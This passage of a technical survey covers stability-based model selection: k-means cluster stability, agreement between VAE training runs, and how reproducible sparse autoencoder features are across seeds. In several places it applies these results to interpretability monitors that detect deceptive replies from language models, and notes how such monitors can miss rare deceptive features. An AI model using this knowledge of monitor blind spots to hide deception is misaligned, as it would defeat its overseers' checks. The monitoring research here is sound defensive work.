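The theorem describes the limit of very large samples, but real samples are finite. Shamir and Tishby argued in *Cluster Stability for Finite Samples* (2007) that the method can still work if instability shrinks faster for the right number of clusters than for the wrong ones. Suppose instability is $0.1/\sqrt{n}$ for one $k$ and $0.4/\sqrt{n}$ for another. Both go to zero, but the second is always four times as large, and a careful enough comparison will detect the difference.

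They proved that this happens for a mixture of three well-separated Gaussian groups on a line, at $-\mu$, 0 and $\mu$, with two thirds of the points in the first group and a sixth in each of the others. The method picks $k=3$ over 2 and 4 with high probability, however large the sample. Simulations with up to about four million points gave the same result, and the failure rate did not rise with sample size.

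Stability depends on how many points lie near the boundaries between clusters, because new samples move each boundary slightly and only points near it change clusters. At $k=4$, a boundary runs through the middle of a group, where there are many points. At $k=2$, the best solution merges the two small groups and puts its boundary at $-\mu/4$, fairly close to the group at 0. At $k=3$, the boundaries are at $-\mu/2$ and $\mu/2$, halfway between neighboring groups, where there are few points.

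This reasoning depends on where the groups are. In a later paper, *Model Selection and Stability in k-means Clustering* (2008), Shamir and Tishby calculated the limit of the rescaled instability, $\sqrt{n}$ times the disagreement, for k-means under fairly mild conditions. They also simulated three separated groups, one farther from the other two, and found that the most stable number of clusters was 2. They note that this answer is not unreasonable, since the data have a hierarchy, but that choosing by stability may favor the hierarchy's higher levels whether or not the user wants them.

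The groups at 0, 2 and 20 have the same kind of hierarchy. At $k=2$ the boundary is at 10.5, in a wide gap, while $k=3$ adds a boundary at 1, in a much narrower gap. If the groups had Gaussian tails, more points would lie near 1 than near 10.5, and $k=2$ would be more stable at any sample size. The silhouette score was also higher for the merged grouping, so agreement between the two criteria would not be a reason to trust that grouping.

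Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008), in *Relating clustering stability to properties of cluster boundaries*, made the role of boundaries more precise, again assuming a unique best grouping. Draw a strip of width $\gamma$ around the boundaries of that grouping, and let $\delta$ be the chance that a sample's boundaries stray outside it. If two samples' boundaries both stay inside, only points in the strip can change groups. This gives

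$$\text{Instab}(k,n) \le 2\delta + P(\text{strip})$$

where $P(\text{strip})$ is the share of the data inside it. With a large sample and a narrow strip, high instability therefore means that many points lie near the boundaries, which is a good reason to distrust a grouping. Low instability doesn't prove the opposite. Ben-David and von Luxburg constructed stable groupings whose boundaries run through dense regions. In these examples, as von Luxburg explains, new samples move the centres parallel to the boundary, so the boundary hardly moves. Von Luxburg considers such cases artificial and expects them to be rare in practice.

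The lack of guarantees for finite samples seems a more serious problem for users. Ben-David and von Luxburg showed that, without strong assumptions about the distribution, nobody can bound how far the stability measured on a finite sample is from its true value. Shamir and Tishby proved a similar result for $k=3$. For any sample size, there is a distribution for which the disagreement eventually vanishes even after rescaling, but at some larger sample size there is still at least a one in three chance that two groupings disagree on more than a quarter of all pairs of points. A user can't rule out such a distribution from the sample alone.

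### Random starts and local optima

All of these results assume an algorithm that always finds the global minimum of its objective. The k-means algorithm that people run in practice starts with $k$ centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. It can stop at a local optimum, a grouping that these steps can't improve even though a better one exists. Different starting centres can therefore give different groupings of the same data, even when there is a single best grouping.

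This can make the right number look worse. Suppose we run k-means once on the original groups at 0, 2 and 20, with three random data points as starting centres. If at least two of them are in the group at 20, k-means splits that group and merges the other two. This happens in 7 out of 27 runs (26%), and the rest find the correct groups, so two runs will disagree 38% of the time. With $k=2$, any two different starting points lead to the same grouping, with the groups at 0 and 2 merged. Choosing by stability would therefore give $k=2$, even with more data. Running k-means many times on each sample and keeping the result with the lowest within-cluster sum of squares would make $k=3$ stable again, but $k=2$ would remain just as stable.

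However, local optima can also make the method more useful. Bubeck, Meilă and von Luxburg (2009), in *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm*, studied starting rules that usually put at least one centre in every true group. If the groups are well separated, centres tend to stay in the groups where they start. With the right $k$, each group gets one centre and every run gives the same clustering. When $k$ is too large, the group that gets an extra centre varies between runs. In the example with the widened group, a fourth centre that starts in the group at 0 would stay there, even though splitting the group at 20 would give a lower k-means objective. So random starts can reveal that $k$ is too large even when the best solution is unique.

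Bubeck and colleagues proved this only for two Gaussian groups on a line, with unlimited data. With two centres, their worked example needs the groups to be 7 standard deviations apart. With three centres and groups 14.5 standard deviations apart, half of the runs split one group and half split the other, provided the starting rule is equally likely to put the extra centre in either. They also simulated more realistic cases, with samples of 100 points. For four groups of unequal size in two dimensions, and for ten groups in ten dimensions, instability had a clear minimum around the correct number when the starting centres varied, but not when only the sample varied. They expected keeping the best of 50 restarts to weaken the effect, but it made little difference.

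The proofs and simulations don't help much when $k$ is too small. Von Luxburg gives an example with three groups, at (−5, −7), (−5, 7) and (5, 7), and $k=2$. When the groups are equally large, k-means nearly always merges the top two, so the wrong number is stable. If the top right group has 60% of the points and the others have 20% each, some runs merge the top two and others the left two, so the stability changes even though the number of groups doesn't.

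Von Luxburg is still cautiously optimistic about using stability with k-means, and considers the results on random starts the strongest evidence for it. The method has a good chance of finding the right number of clusters when the data contain a few compact, well-separated groups (closer to 10 than to 100) and the candidate values of $k$ are similar. When groups are long or irregular, k-means has to cut each of them into several round pieces. Von Luxburg thinks the choice of $k$ is then not very important, since it hardly matters whether a group is split into five pieces or seven. However, it would matter for a monitor that reads only one of the pieces, since the monitor would miss the deceptive replies in the others.

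## Choosing image models by agreement between training runs

Agreement between training runs can also help to choose a neural network. Researchers have tested this on thousands of image models for which they knew the correct answers. They wanted disentangled models, in which each factor of an image, such as position, colour or size, has its own latent. A monitor needs similarly separate features, because a latent that mixes deception with formality will raise alerts for both.

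### Images with known factors

Programs generate the test images, so the factors behind each one are known exactly. Each image in the dSprites dataset shows one shape on a blank background. The dataset covers every combination of 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions, which gives 737,280 images. The 3D Shapes dataset shows an object in a room and has six factors, including the colours of the floor, wall and object.

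Most of the models were variational autoencoders (VAEs). Like an SAE, a VAE encodes its input and then rebuilds it, but these VAEs had only ten latents. The encoder gives each latent a mean and a noise level, and the decoder receives the noisy value. A penalty pulls each latent towards a standard normal distribution, so latents with very little noise are penalized more. The β-VAE multiplies this penalty by a number β, and other variants add terms that penalize dependence between latents.

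Because the factors are known, researchers can use them as labels to score a trained model. One common score is the mutual information gap (MIG). For each factor, researchers measure how much information each latent carries about it, subtract the second-highest amount from the highest, and divide by the factor's entropy. The MIG is the average of these values over all factors. It is 1 for a perfect model and 0 if every factor is spread equally over two latents.

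### Why the data can't settle the question

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that images alone can't distinguish separated factors from a mixture of them. Suppose $z_1$ is an object's position and $z_2$ its size, and both are independent standard normal variables. Rotate them by 45 degrees:

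$$u_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The joint density of $z_1$ and $z_2$ depends only on $z_1^2+z_2^2$, which equals $u_1^2+u_2^2$, so $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent standard normal variables. A decoder that receives them can undo the rotation and produce the same image. The two models therefore produce the same images with the same probabilities, and we can't tell them apart by collecting more images, even though one has a MIG of 1 and the other a MIG of 0.

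The theorem applies to any two or more independent factors with a probability density. There are infinitely many ways to transform them so that every new variable depends on every old one but the joint distribution stays the same. For example, one can convert uniform factors to normal variables, rotate them, and convert the results back to uniform variables.

Locatello and colleagues left open the possibility that the task can be done in practice. A training method may favour some solutions over others, and real data may have a structure that makes the favoured solution the right one. But both conditions have to hold, and nobody can confirm the second from the images.

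### Training losses as a guide

The same paper tested whether people could pick good models without labels. The researchers trained more than 12,000 models, using six VAE variants at six penalty strengths with 50 seeds each on seven datasets. The choice of variant explained only 37% of the variance in the label-based scores. Variant and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the other 41%. A run with a bad setting and a lucky seed often beat one with a good setting and an unlucky seed. In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025), a label-based score called DCI ranged from 0.157 to 0.471 across seeds, even for one method (β-VAE) on one dataset (dSprites).

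Locatello and colleagues then compared the label-based scores with quantities that need no labels, including the reconstruction error, the penalty and the full training objective. They found some correlations but no clear pattern across datasets. Borrowing settings from a labelled dataset also helped little. Settings borrowed from a different dataset did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 59% of the time, and only 55% of the time when the label-based score was also different. The researchers called model selection without labels an unsolved problem.

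### Comparing the runs with each other

Each of those label-free scores is computed from a single model. Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, proposed comparing models instead. They expected disentangled models to resemble each other and entangled models to mix the factors in different ways. Their method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), trains models with several random seeds at each hyperparameter setting and compares each model with others from the same setting.

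To compare two models, it runs both on the same images and measures how similar each latent in one is to each latent in the other. The main version predicts each latent of one model from all the latents of the other with a sparse linear regression, and uses the sizes of the weights as similarities. Signs don't matter, because one model may encode left to right and the other right to left. If $R_{ab}$ is the similarity between latent $a$ of the first model and latent $b$ of the second, the score for the pair is

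$$\text{UDR}_{ij} = \frac{1}{d_i+d_j}\left[\sum_b \frac{(\max_a R_{ab})^2}{\sum_a R_{ab}} + \sum_a \frac{(\max_b R_{ab})^2}{\sum_b R_{ab}}\right]$$

The outer sums include only informative latents, those that the penalty has not effectively switched off. $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the counts of these latents. A model's final score is the median over all its comparisons.

Each term is large when a latent has one strong match and no weaker matches. If two models have the same two latents, in any order, every term is 1 and so is the score. If the second model's latents are the 45-degree mixtures from above, all four similarities are about 0.71, each term is $0.5/1.41$, and the score falls to 0.35. But if both models have learned the same mixtures, the score is 1 again.

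Duan and colleagues applied UDR to 5,400 models, one for each combination of six VAE variants, six settings, 50 seeds and three datasets. Two of the datasets, dSprites and 3D Shapes, had full labels, and their models came from Locatello and colleagues. The table gives the rank correlations between UDR and MIG for three of the variants. "All models" refers to a version of UDR that compares models across settings as well as seeds.

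| VAE variant | dSprites, same setting | dSprites, all models | 3D Shapes, same setting | 3D Shapes, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| TC-VAE | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| DIP-VAE | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

UDR's correlation with four label-based scores averaged 0.54 within settings and 0.60 across all models. The label-based scores correlated with one another at only 0.67 on average, so UDR agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with each other. UDR's correlation with one of these scores was 0.51 when it used five comparisons per model and 0.61 when it used 45.

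These are good results for a method without labels, but they probably make it look slightly better than it is. The models included plain VAEs with β set to 1, which people already expected to disentangle poorly, and easy cases like these raise a rank correlation.

Some of the disagreement may come from flaws in the label-based scores. They are calculated against a single list of factors treated as correct, so a model that represents colour by hue and saturation loses points if the list uses red, green and blue. UDR disagreed most with DCI on β-VAEs trained on dSprites. Duan and colleagues looked at how the images changed as they varied each latent, and judged that UDR had ranked the models better. They may well be right, but they judged by eye from a few examples.

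### Why separate runs can agree

*Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) explains why agreement works even though the data can't distinguish a mixture from the separated factors, and UDR relies on this explanation. VAEs behave locally like principal component analysis (PCA), which describes data by perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. This results from an implementation choice to have the encoder add independent noise to each latent, because rotating the latents changes how much that noise degrades the reconstruction.

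A linear example shows the effect. Suppose one unit of the first factor changes the image by 3, one unit of the second changes it by 1, and the two changes are perpendicular. The latents have noise with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$. When the noise is small, the penalty depends on the noise only through the product $s_1 s_2$, so we fix that product at $c$.

With one factor per latent, the noise adds $9s_1^2 + s_2^2$ to the squared reconstruction error. This is smallest, at $6c$, when the second latent is three times as noisy as the first. With 45-degree mixtures, both latents affect the image equally, and the noise adds $5(s_1^2+s_2^2)$, which is at least $10c$. The separated version therefore has the lower loss, and training runs with different seeds should tend to reach it.

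This preference makes agreement informative, but it depends on how much each factor changes the pixels, not on what the factor means. If both factors in the example changed the image by the same amount, no rotation would be preferred, and nothing would make the runs agree. If the directions of greatest variation were mixtures of the factors, the runs could all learn the same mixtures.

In *From Core to Detail*, Galperin and Köthe (2026) trained normalizing flows, with and without a built-in preference, on small photographs of faces. These networks convert an image into as many latents as it has pixel values, and back, without loss. A plain flow's latents are normally distributed, and its training doesn't favour any rotation of them. Two plain flows with different seeds shared none of their 2,352 features. With an added penalty that pushes the latents to change the image in perpendicular directions,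 two runs shared 121 on average.

However, a less reproducible model scored higher on a measure based on labelled face attributes. Weakening the penalty left only 25 shared features but raised the score from 0.72 to 1.00. PCA reproduced about 650 components, as it does by construction, and scored 0.52.

### Small changes to the images

Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, tested how much disentanglement in VAEs depends on convenient data. They took the most entangled β-VAE from several runs and trained another network to add a faint pattern to every image. The pattern left the factors behind each image unchanged but made the entangled encoding easier to decode and the disentangled one harder.

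On 3D Shapes, the β-VAE's average MIG fell from 0.60 to 0.09. With random noise of the same maximum size, it was 0.66, so the loss of image quality didn't cause the drop. Average MIG rose from 0.44 to 0.47 for a method that relies on the order of images in time instead of a VAE.

Zietlow and colleagues didn't calculate UDR on the altered images, though doing so would be useful. If the runs mix the factors in different ways, UDR should fall and give a correct warning. If the pattern leads all the runs to the same mixture, UDR would stay high while MIG collapsed. Duan and colleagues only expected their assumption to hold for "non-adversarial" datasets, but a user without labels can't easily tell whether a natural dataset has this kind of structure.

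### Agreement on only the easiest factors

Estermann, Marks and Yanik (2020) found a more ordinary failure when they used UDR to steer training in *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time*. They trained models with a range of settings, using five seeds for each, and repeatedly replaced the settings with the lowest UDR with altered copies of those with the highest. The models selected this way consistently learned only the factors that change the most pixels. One had a UDR of 0.899 but a MIG of 0.198 and a DCI score of 0.210.

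UDR does not penalise models for missing factors. Two models that have learned only horizontal and vertical position can score 1, the same as two that have learned every factor. Duan and colleagues listed this limitation and noted that incomplete models often score higher because current methods give up some factors to separate the others more cleanly. They suggested comparing models with the same number of informative latents. For a monitor, the missing factors could easily be the important ones, since a rare behaviour may account for very little of the variation in a model's activations.

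Estermann and colleagues treated the latents learned so far as labels, selected images in which those latents hardly varied, and trained again. In one sequence of runs on dSprites, the models learned position first, then size, then rotation and shape. The researchers used the collected labels to train a final model, which beat earlier label-free methods on both datasets and came close to one trained with true labels. But the final model they examined on dSprites learned only position and size, as did the model trained with true labels.

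UDR also depends on the other models in the comparison. One good model among many bad ones will get a low score, because nothing else resembles it.

### What became of the method

*InfoGAN-CR and ModelCentrality* (2019) applied a similar idea to another family of image generators, scoring each model by its closeness to the others. The selected models beat competing models tuned with labels. But the paper also introduced a new training method, so the improvement can't be attributed to the selection rule alone.

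Selection by agreement did not become the standard solution. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) still calls model selection without labels a significant open problem and tunes its models with true labels.

In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) have since separated the two properties that UDR connects. A representation is statistically identifiable if every optimal training run gives the same one, up to simple changes such as reordering. It is structurally identifiable if it also matches the true factors. They prove statistical identifiability under mild conditions on the model. To prove structural identifiability, they need assumptions about the world: the factors must be independent and not normally distributed, and the process that turns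 them into images must roughly preserve distances. These assumptions rule out the rotation and the stretching in the impossibility argument.

They trained ordinary autoencoders and then rotated the latents with independent component analysis, which looks for directions where the values are as far from a normal distribution as possible. Over four datasets, the rotation raised a score for whether each latent captures a single factor, from 0.39 to 0.65. The β-VAE scored 0.59. But they used labels to choose the training settings, so the result doesn't show that someone without labels would have found these models.

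Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, also used UDR to choose settings for autoencoders trained on the differences between a language model's activations on paired texts. Scores for recovering the true concepts typically correlated with UDR. They also proved that the training objective recovers the concepts that change between texts, up to order and scale, if activations are linear in the concepts and no two concepts always change together. The second assumption excludes the case in which an SAE merges two features and every seed agrees on the result.

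## Sparse autoencoder features that reappear across training runs

Researchers can also test SAE latents by retraining the SAE with a different seed and checking which latents reappear. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only about 30% of the latents in a 131,000-latent SAE for Llama 3 8B had a counterpart in a second SAE trained on the same data. For Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, 42% of 32,768 latents did. They concluded that an SAE offers one useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

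### Matching latents

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one run may correspond to latent 9,000 in another. Researchers usually compare decoder directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent in the first SAE with the most similar latent in the second, so several latents can share the same match. One-to-one matching uses each latent at most once, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity.

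Paulo and Belrose ran the one-to-one matching twice, once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same counterpart and both similarities were at least 0.7.

A cosine similarity of 0.7, or an angle of about 46 degrees, is far too high to be chance. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, and in a space that large even the nearest of 16,384 random directions almost never reaches a similarity of 0.2. But two latents can pass the threshold and still differ considerably. The merged latent described earlier, halfway between two perpendicular features, has a similarity of 0.707 to each. If one run learns the merged latent and another learns the two features separately, nearest-neighbour matching counts all three latents as matched. One-to-one matching leaves one of the separate latents unmatched. With a threshold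 of 0.75, all three are unmatched.

Training more SAEs only slowly reduces the share of latents that appear in just one run. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, and about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents still had a clear meaning. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict where it fired with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Yet the latent matched to it in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10.

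### How often each latent comes back

With only two runs, a latent either reappears or doesn't. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 so that they could estimate a probability for each latent. Each SAE had 16,384 latents and kept the 64 largest for every token. The data and their order were the same in every run, and only the initial weights differed. If $e_i^{(0)}$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$ in one chosen SAE and $e_j^{(r)}$ that of latent $j$ in run $r$, the reappearance probability is

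$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{r=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j \cos\big(e_i^{(0)}, e_j^{(r)}\big) \ge 0.7\right\}$$

On average, a latent had at least one sufficiently similar latent in about 75% of the other 95 SAEs. Roughly half of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and Gerasimov and colleagues call these stable. Just under a tenth were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share at first, but it levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens.

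They matched latents by nearest neighbour, and one-to-one matching gave nearly the same set of matched latents. A higher threshold lowered the stable share and raised the unstable share for every type of SAE they tried, but it didn't change the order of the types.

Unstable latents also fire less often than stable ones, on an average of 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. Many unstable latents respond to spelling, such as words that start with "Tro" or contain "cran", while stable ones more often respond to phrases or to how a word functions in a sentence. Among latents with reasonably accurate machine-written descriptions, "substring" appeared in the descriptions of 38.9% of unstable latents and 11.3% of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%. Using only the descriptions, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy on a test set of 100.

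Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the latents matter by setting some of them to zero. They removed either random stable latents or four times as many unstable ones, because unstable latents fire less. They then measured how well the SAE still rebuilt the activations and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token when using the damaged reconstruction. Removing even a large number of unstable latents did little harm on either measure, while removing far fewer stable latents did much more.

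This is good evidence that stable latents carry most of the information GPT-2 uses on ordinary text. It's weaker evidence about which latents belong in a monitor, because both measures are averages over all tokens. A latent that fires only on a few deceptive transcripts hardly changes either average, however well it detects deception.

The researchers also ran a null control by training SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply over a wide range of thresholds, although some latents from the random model still got high explanation scores. The training method and the text therefore can't produce as many stable latents without a trained model. Two runs could still combine the same features in the same way, so a stable latent doesn't necessarily match one true feature.

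### Different latents, same subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues found that individual unstable latents change from run to run but stay in much the same subspace. For equally large samples, the effective rank (roughly the number of dimensions over which a group's directions spread) was 59–65% of the 768 dimensions for unstable latents and 80–81% for stable ones. The main directions of one run's unstable latents also accounted for other runs' unstable latents nearly as well as for that run's own.

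Two training runs can produce SAEs whose latents don't match, even when both SAEs represent the same real two-dimensional structure. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle, which lies in a plane in its activation space. An SAE can cover the plane with three latents 120 degrees apart, since every point is a positive combination of the two nearest ones. If all times are equally common, rotating the three latents by 60 degrees gives an equally good solution. If a second run learns the rotated solution, each latent is 60 degrees from its closest counterpart, with a cosine of 0.5, so no latent has a match.

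Suppose a monitor has to detect midnight. The SAE from one run might have a latent that points directly at midnight, while in the SAE from the other run, midnight falls halfway between two latents and both fire. Each of those two latents also fires at many other times of day, so a monitor that reads only one will raise false alarms. The second SAE contains the same information, but the monitor has to combine two latents to get it.

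In a plane, the effect on reappearance is fairly mild. If the three latents turn by a random angle, the nearest counterpart is within 46 degrees about three times out of four. Reappearance rates near zero require a shared subspace with many more dimensions, where two arbitrary directions are rarely that close. The measured subspaces have around 450 to 500 dimensions, which is large enough, but knowing a subspace of that size does little to narrow down the choice of direction.

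Gerasimov and colleagues tested the explanation on artificial activations with 32 entries. They created 80 features with general directions and 20 more that all lay in one plane, and made each activation by adding up eight features. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true features poorly. That is less often than in the time-of-day example, probably because the learned directions didn't stay exactly in the plane. Their subspace was still more similar between runs than expected by chance. Clustering the SAE's reconstruction errors partly recovered the true features, but this required knowing the number of features.

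Unstable latents can indicate real features that the SAE has failed to separate. As Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge, the artificial model shows that this mechanism can produce unstable latents, but it doesn't show that the mechanism explains every unstable latent in a real language model.

### Average agreement as a standard

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, are more optimistic than Paulo and Belrose. They want researchers to report agreement between runs routinely, next to reconstruction error and sparsity. Otherwise, someone who spends months describing latents may have to start again after the next training run. Their measure is the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries of $n$ latents, with directions $a_i$ and $b_j$ of length one, it is

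$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}|a_i \cdot b_j|$$

where $M$ is a one-to-one matching. In words, it is the average similarity under the best possible pairing, ignoring signs. When the true features are known, the same formula can compare a dictionary with them, and Song and colleagues call this score GT-MCC.

On Pythia-160M, SAEs that keep the $k$ largest latents (TopK SAEs) reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80. This is a best case, because the researchers chose the training settings that gave the highest PW-MCC. Even at this score, many latents can lack a good match. A sixth of the roughly 16,400 pairs had a similarity below 0.58. Matched latents with more similar directions also had more similar descriptions. A language model rated the similarity of the descriptions at 8.3 out of 10 for the closest pairs and 1.7 for the most distant.

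A uniqueness theorem supports trusting features that training runs agree on. Suppose every activation is an exact combination of at most $k$ dictionary directions, and different combinations of this size always give different activations. If the data contain enough different combinations, any two dictionaries that meet these conditions must be the same, apart from the order and scale of their latents. If the true features also meet the conditions, the dictionary that the runs agree on must be the true one.

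Real SAEs don't reconstruct activations exactly, and nobody can check whether the data contain the right combinations of features. The theorem requires $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ examples, which is a number with more than 360 digits for 16,384 latents and $k=64$, although far fewer may be enough in practice. Some combinations may never occur, however large the sample, as with the two features behind the merged latent.

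### Whether agreement tracks the true features

Song and colleagues checked PW-MCC on artificial data with known features. The first test used 16 features in eight dimensions and SAEs with 16 latents. TopK SAEs reached a GT-MCC of 0.97, while standard SAEs, which use the summed penalty, reached 0.63. For both types, agreement between runs closely tracked recovery of the true features throughout training.

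The standard SAEs' score of 0.63 is hardly better than chance, though. In only eight dimensions, 16 random directions are never very far from 16 others, so two random sets would score roughly 0.6 after the best one-to-one matching. The two measures may have agreed for standard SAEs only because neither was much above its floor. The 0.80 on Pythia-160M doesn't have this problem, since random directions in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

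Other tests changed the size of the dictionary:

| Artificial data | Recovery of true features (GT-MCC) | Agreement between runs (PW-MCC) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 true features, 160 latents | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 true features, 80 latents | 0.75 | 0.60 |

When a dictionary has too many latents, each true feature has several good matches, and different runs can end up with different extra latents. In this case, agreement between runs was much lower than recovery of the true features. A dictionary with a PW-MCC of 0.77 could therefore contain nearly all the true features, so low agreement isn't a good reason to reject a dictionary.

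*Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports a similar connection over a larger set of artificial conditions. Agreement between decoder directions had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true directions, and the correlation for the latents' values was 0.99. The paper's new training method, ConSDL, recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 settings and gave consistent results between runs. The paper recommends agreement as a complementary measure for real activations, but notes that agreement alone doesn't establish recovery.

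Both sets of results mostly compare whole dictionaries. They suggest that someone choosing between two SAEs should prefer the more consistent one, but someone choosing latents for a monitor has to compare latents within one dictionary. The closest evidence for choosing latents by whether they reappear comes from the artificial model with 80 general features and 20 in a plane, where the features that reappeared were also the ones the SAEs had recovered correctly.

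In these experiments, no SAE agreed closely with other runs while missing the true features. But Song and colleagues drew features at random, so their data didn't include pairs of features that always occur together, where agreement should be most misleading. Tests on data with such pairs would better show whether agreement can replace ground truth.

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) came closer to such a test. The artificial activations had 64 entries and 256 true features, some of them in parent-child pairs in which the child never fired without the parent, just as a feature for dogs implies one for animals. In theory, merging the two features gives the lowest loss in the simplest case of this kind. Plascencia trained 200 standard SAEs, 20 for each of ten conditions. Every SAE rebuilt the activations almost perfectly, but with latents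 that were mostly far from any true feature. The median similarity between a true feature and its nearest latent was between 0.47 and 0.73, compared with about 0.34 for random directions. None of the SAEs recovered all the features, and none merged a pair.

The runs had similar loss and density, and they consistently failed to find the features. Plascencia's main results don't compare latents between seeds, so they don't show high agreement on wrong latents. They do show that similar summary statistics across runs are not evidence that an SAE has found the right features. They also complicate the merged-latent example, which assumed that training reaches the lowest loss. These SAEs apparently didn't reach it, even with twice as much training. Another 3,300 runs with a more common optimizer also produced no full recoveries and no merges.

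Studies also disagree about which type of SAE learns more consistent latents. Paulo and Belrose found that standard SAEs agree more between seeds than TopK SAEs, and Gerasimov and colleagues found the same on GPT-2. Song and colleagues found the opposite on Pythia-160M, where many rare, inconsistent latents lowered the average for standard SAEs. The studies used different settings and measures, so each ranking may be right for its own case. But in the artificial test with 16 features, standard SAEs were far worse than TopK SAEs at recovering the true features, so choosing an SAE type only because its latents reappear more often would be risky.

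### Predicting stability from one run

Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) asked whether a single run is enough to predict which latents will reappear in others. They trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M and called a latent stable if it had a match in both other runs, and unstable if it had a match in neither. They then fitted a simple classifier to six statistics of each latent, including how often and how strongly it fires and how much it contributes to the reconstruction.

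The classifier's area under the curve was 0.869, where 0.5 is chance. Firing frequency alone gave 0.610. The best single statistic, at 0.816, was neighbour crowding, which is the average similarity between a latent's decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE.

Latents in crowded regions were more stable. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought isolated directions would be easier for every run to find and crowded regions would leave more freedom to rotate. The runs do seem to find the same latents in crowded regions, rather than just having more chances there of a match above 0.7. The activations of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with a median of at most 0.03 for the second-best match. When the researchers rotated one of the dictionaries at random, which keeps the crowding but destroys any real correspondence,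 crowding predicted matches no better than chance.

The 0.869 probably overstates how well the method would work on a full dictionary, because Lim and colleagues left out latents that matched in only one of the two other runs, probably the hardest cases. Labels from three seeds are also noisy. A latent with a reappearance probability of 0.6 will match in both other runs, and so count as stable, 36% of the time. But using five seeds instead of three improved the predictions slightly, so label noise is unlikely to explain the result.

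The classifier also worked on larger Pythia models, where it scored at most 0.012 below classifiers fitted to those models' own labels. On GPT-2 it scored 0.772 after the researchers rescaled the statistics for that model. Without rescaling, it scored 0.414, which means it tended to rank unstable latents above stable ones.

This could save a lot of computing for a monitor. But the classifier is trained to predict whether a latent will reappear, not whether it detects the right thing, so its errors add to those of the stability criterion. All the runs also used the data in the same order, which Lim and colleagues think made the latents easier to match.

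### More data and larger dictionaries

An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately long before its latents stop changing. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's strict definition of a shared latent. For one type of TopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the percentage of shared latents rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference's by 25 million tokens, and several other benchmark scores didn't improve consistently with more data. A developer who stops training when the reconstruction error levels off could therefore end up with latents that more training would have changed.

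Even at 5 million tokens, matching the encoders and matching the decoders gave the same counterpart for 67% of latents. But matched latents can fire on different things. In one pair, the latent from the smaller run fired on medical topics and its counterpart fired on mathematical expressions and code. Two of the three example pairs in Ghosh and colleagues' paper also have the same index in both SAEs. This would be very unlikely if the runs had started from unrelated weights, so some of the agreement may come from a shared starting point.

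The size of the dictionary also changes which latents an SAE learns. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, found that many latents persist in larger SAEs, despite the common worry that broad latents will split into narrower ones. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text also shared 26–59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis.

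Their theory gives a reason. Suppose activations are sparse sums of true features, and let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active. If $T(m)$ is the sum of these shares for all features except the $m$ most common, a sufficiently well-trained dictionary of size $m$ recovers every feature with

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

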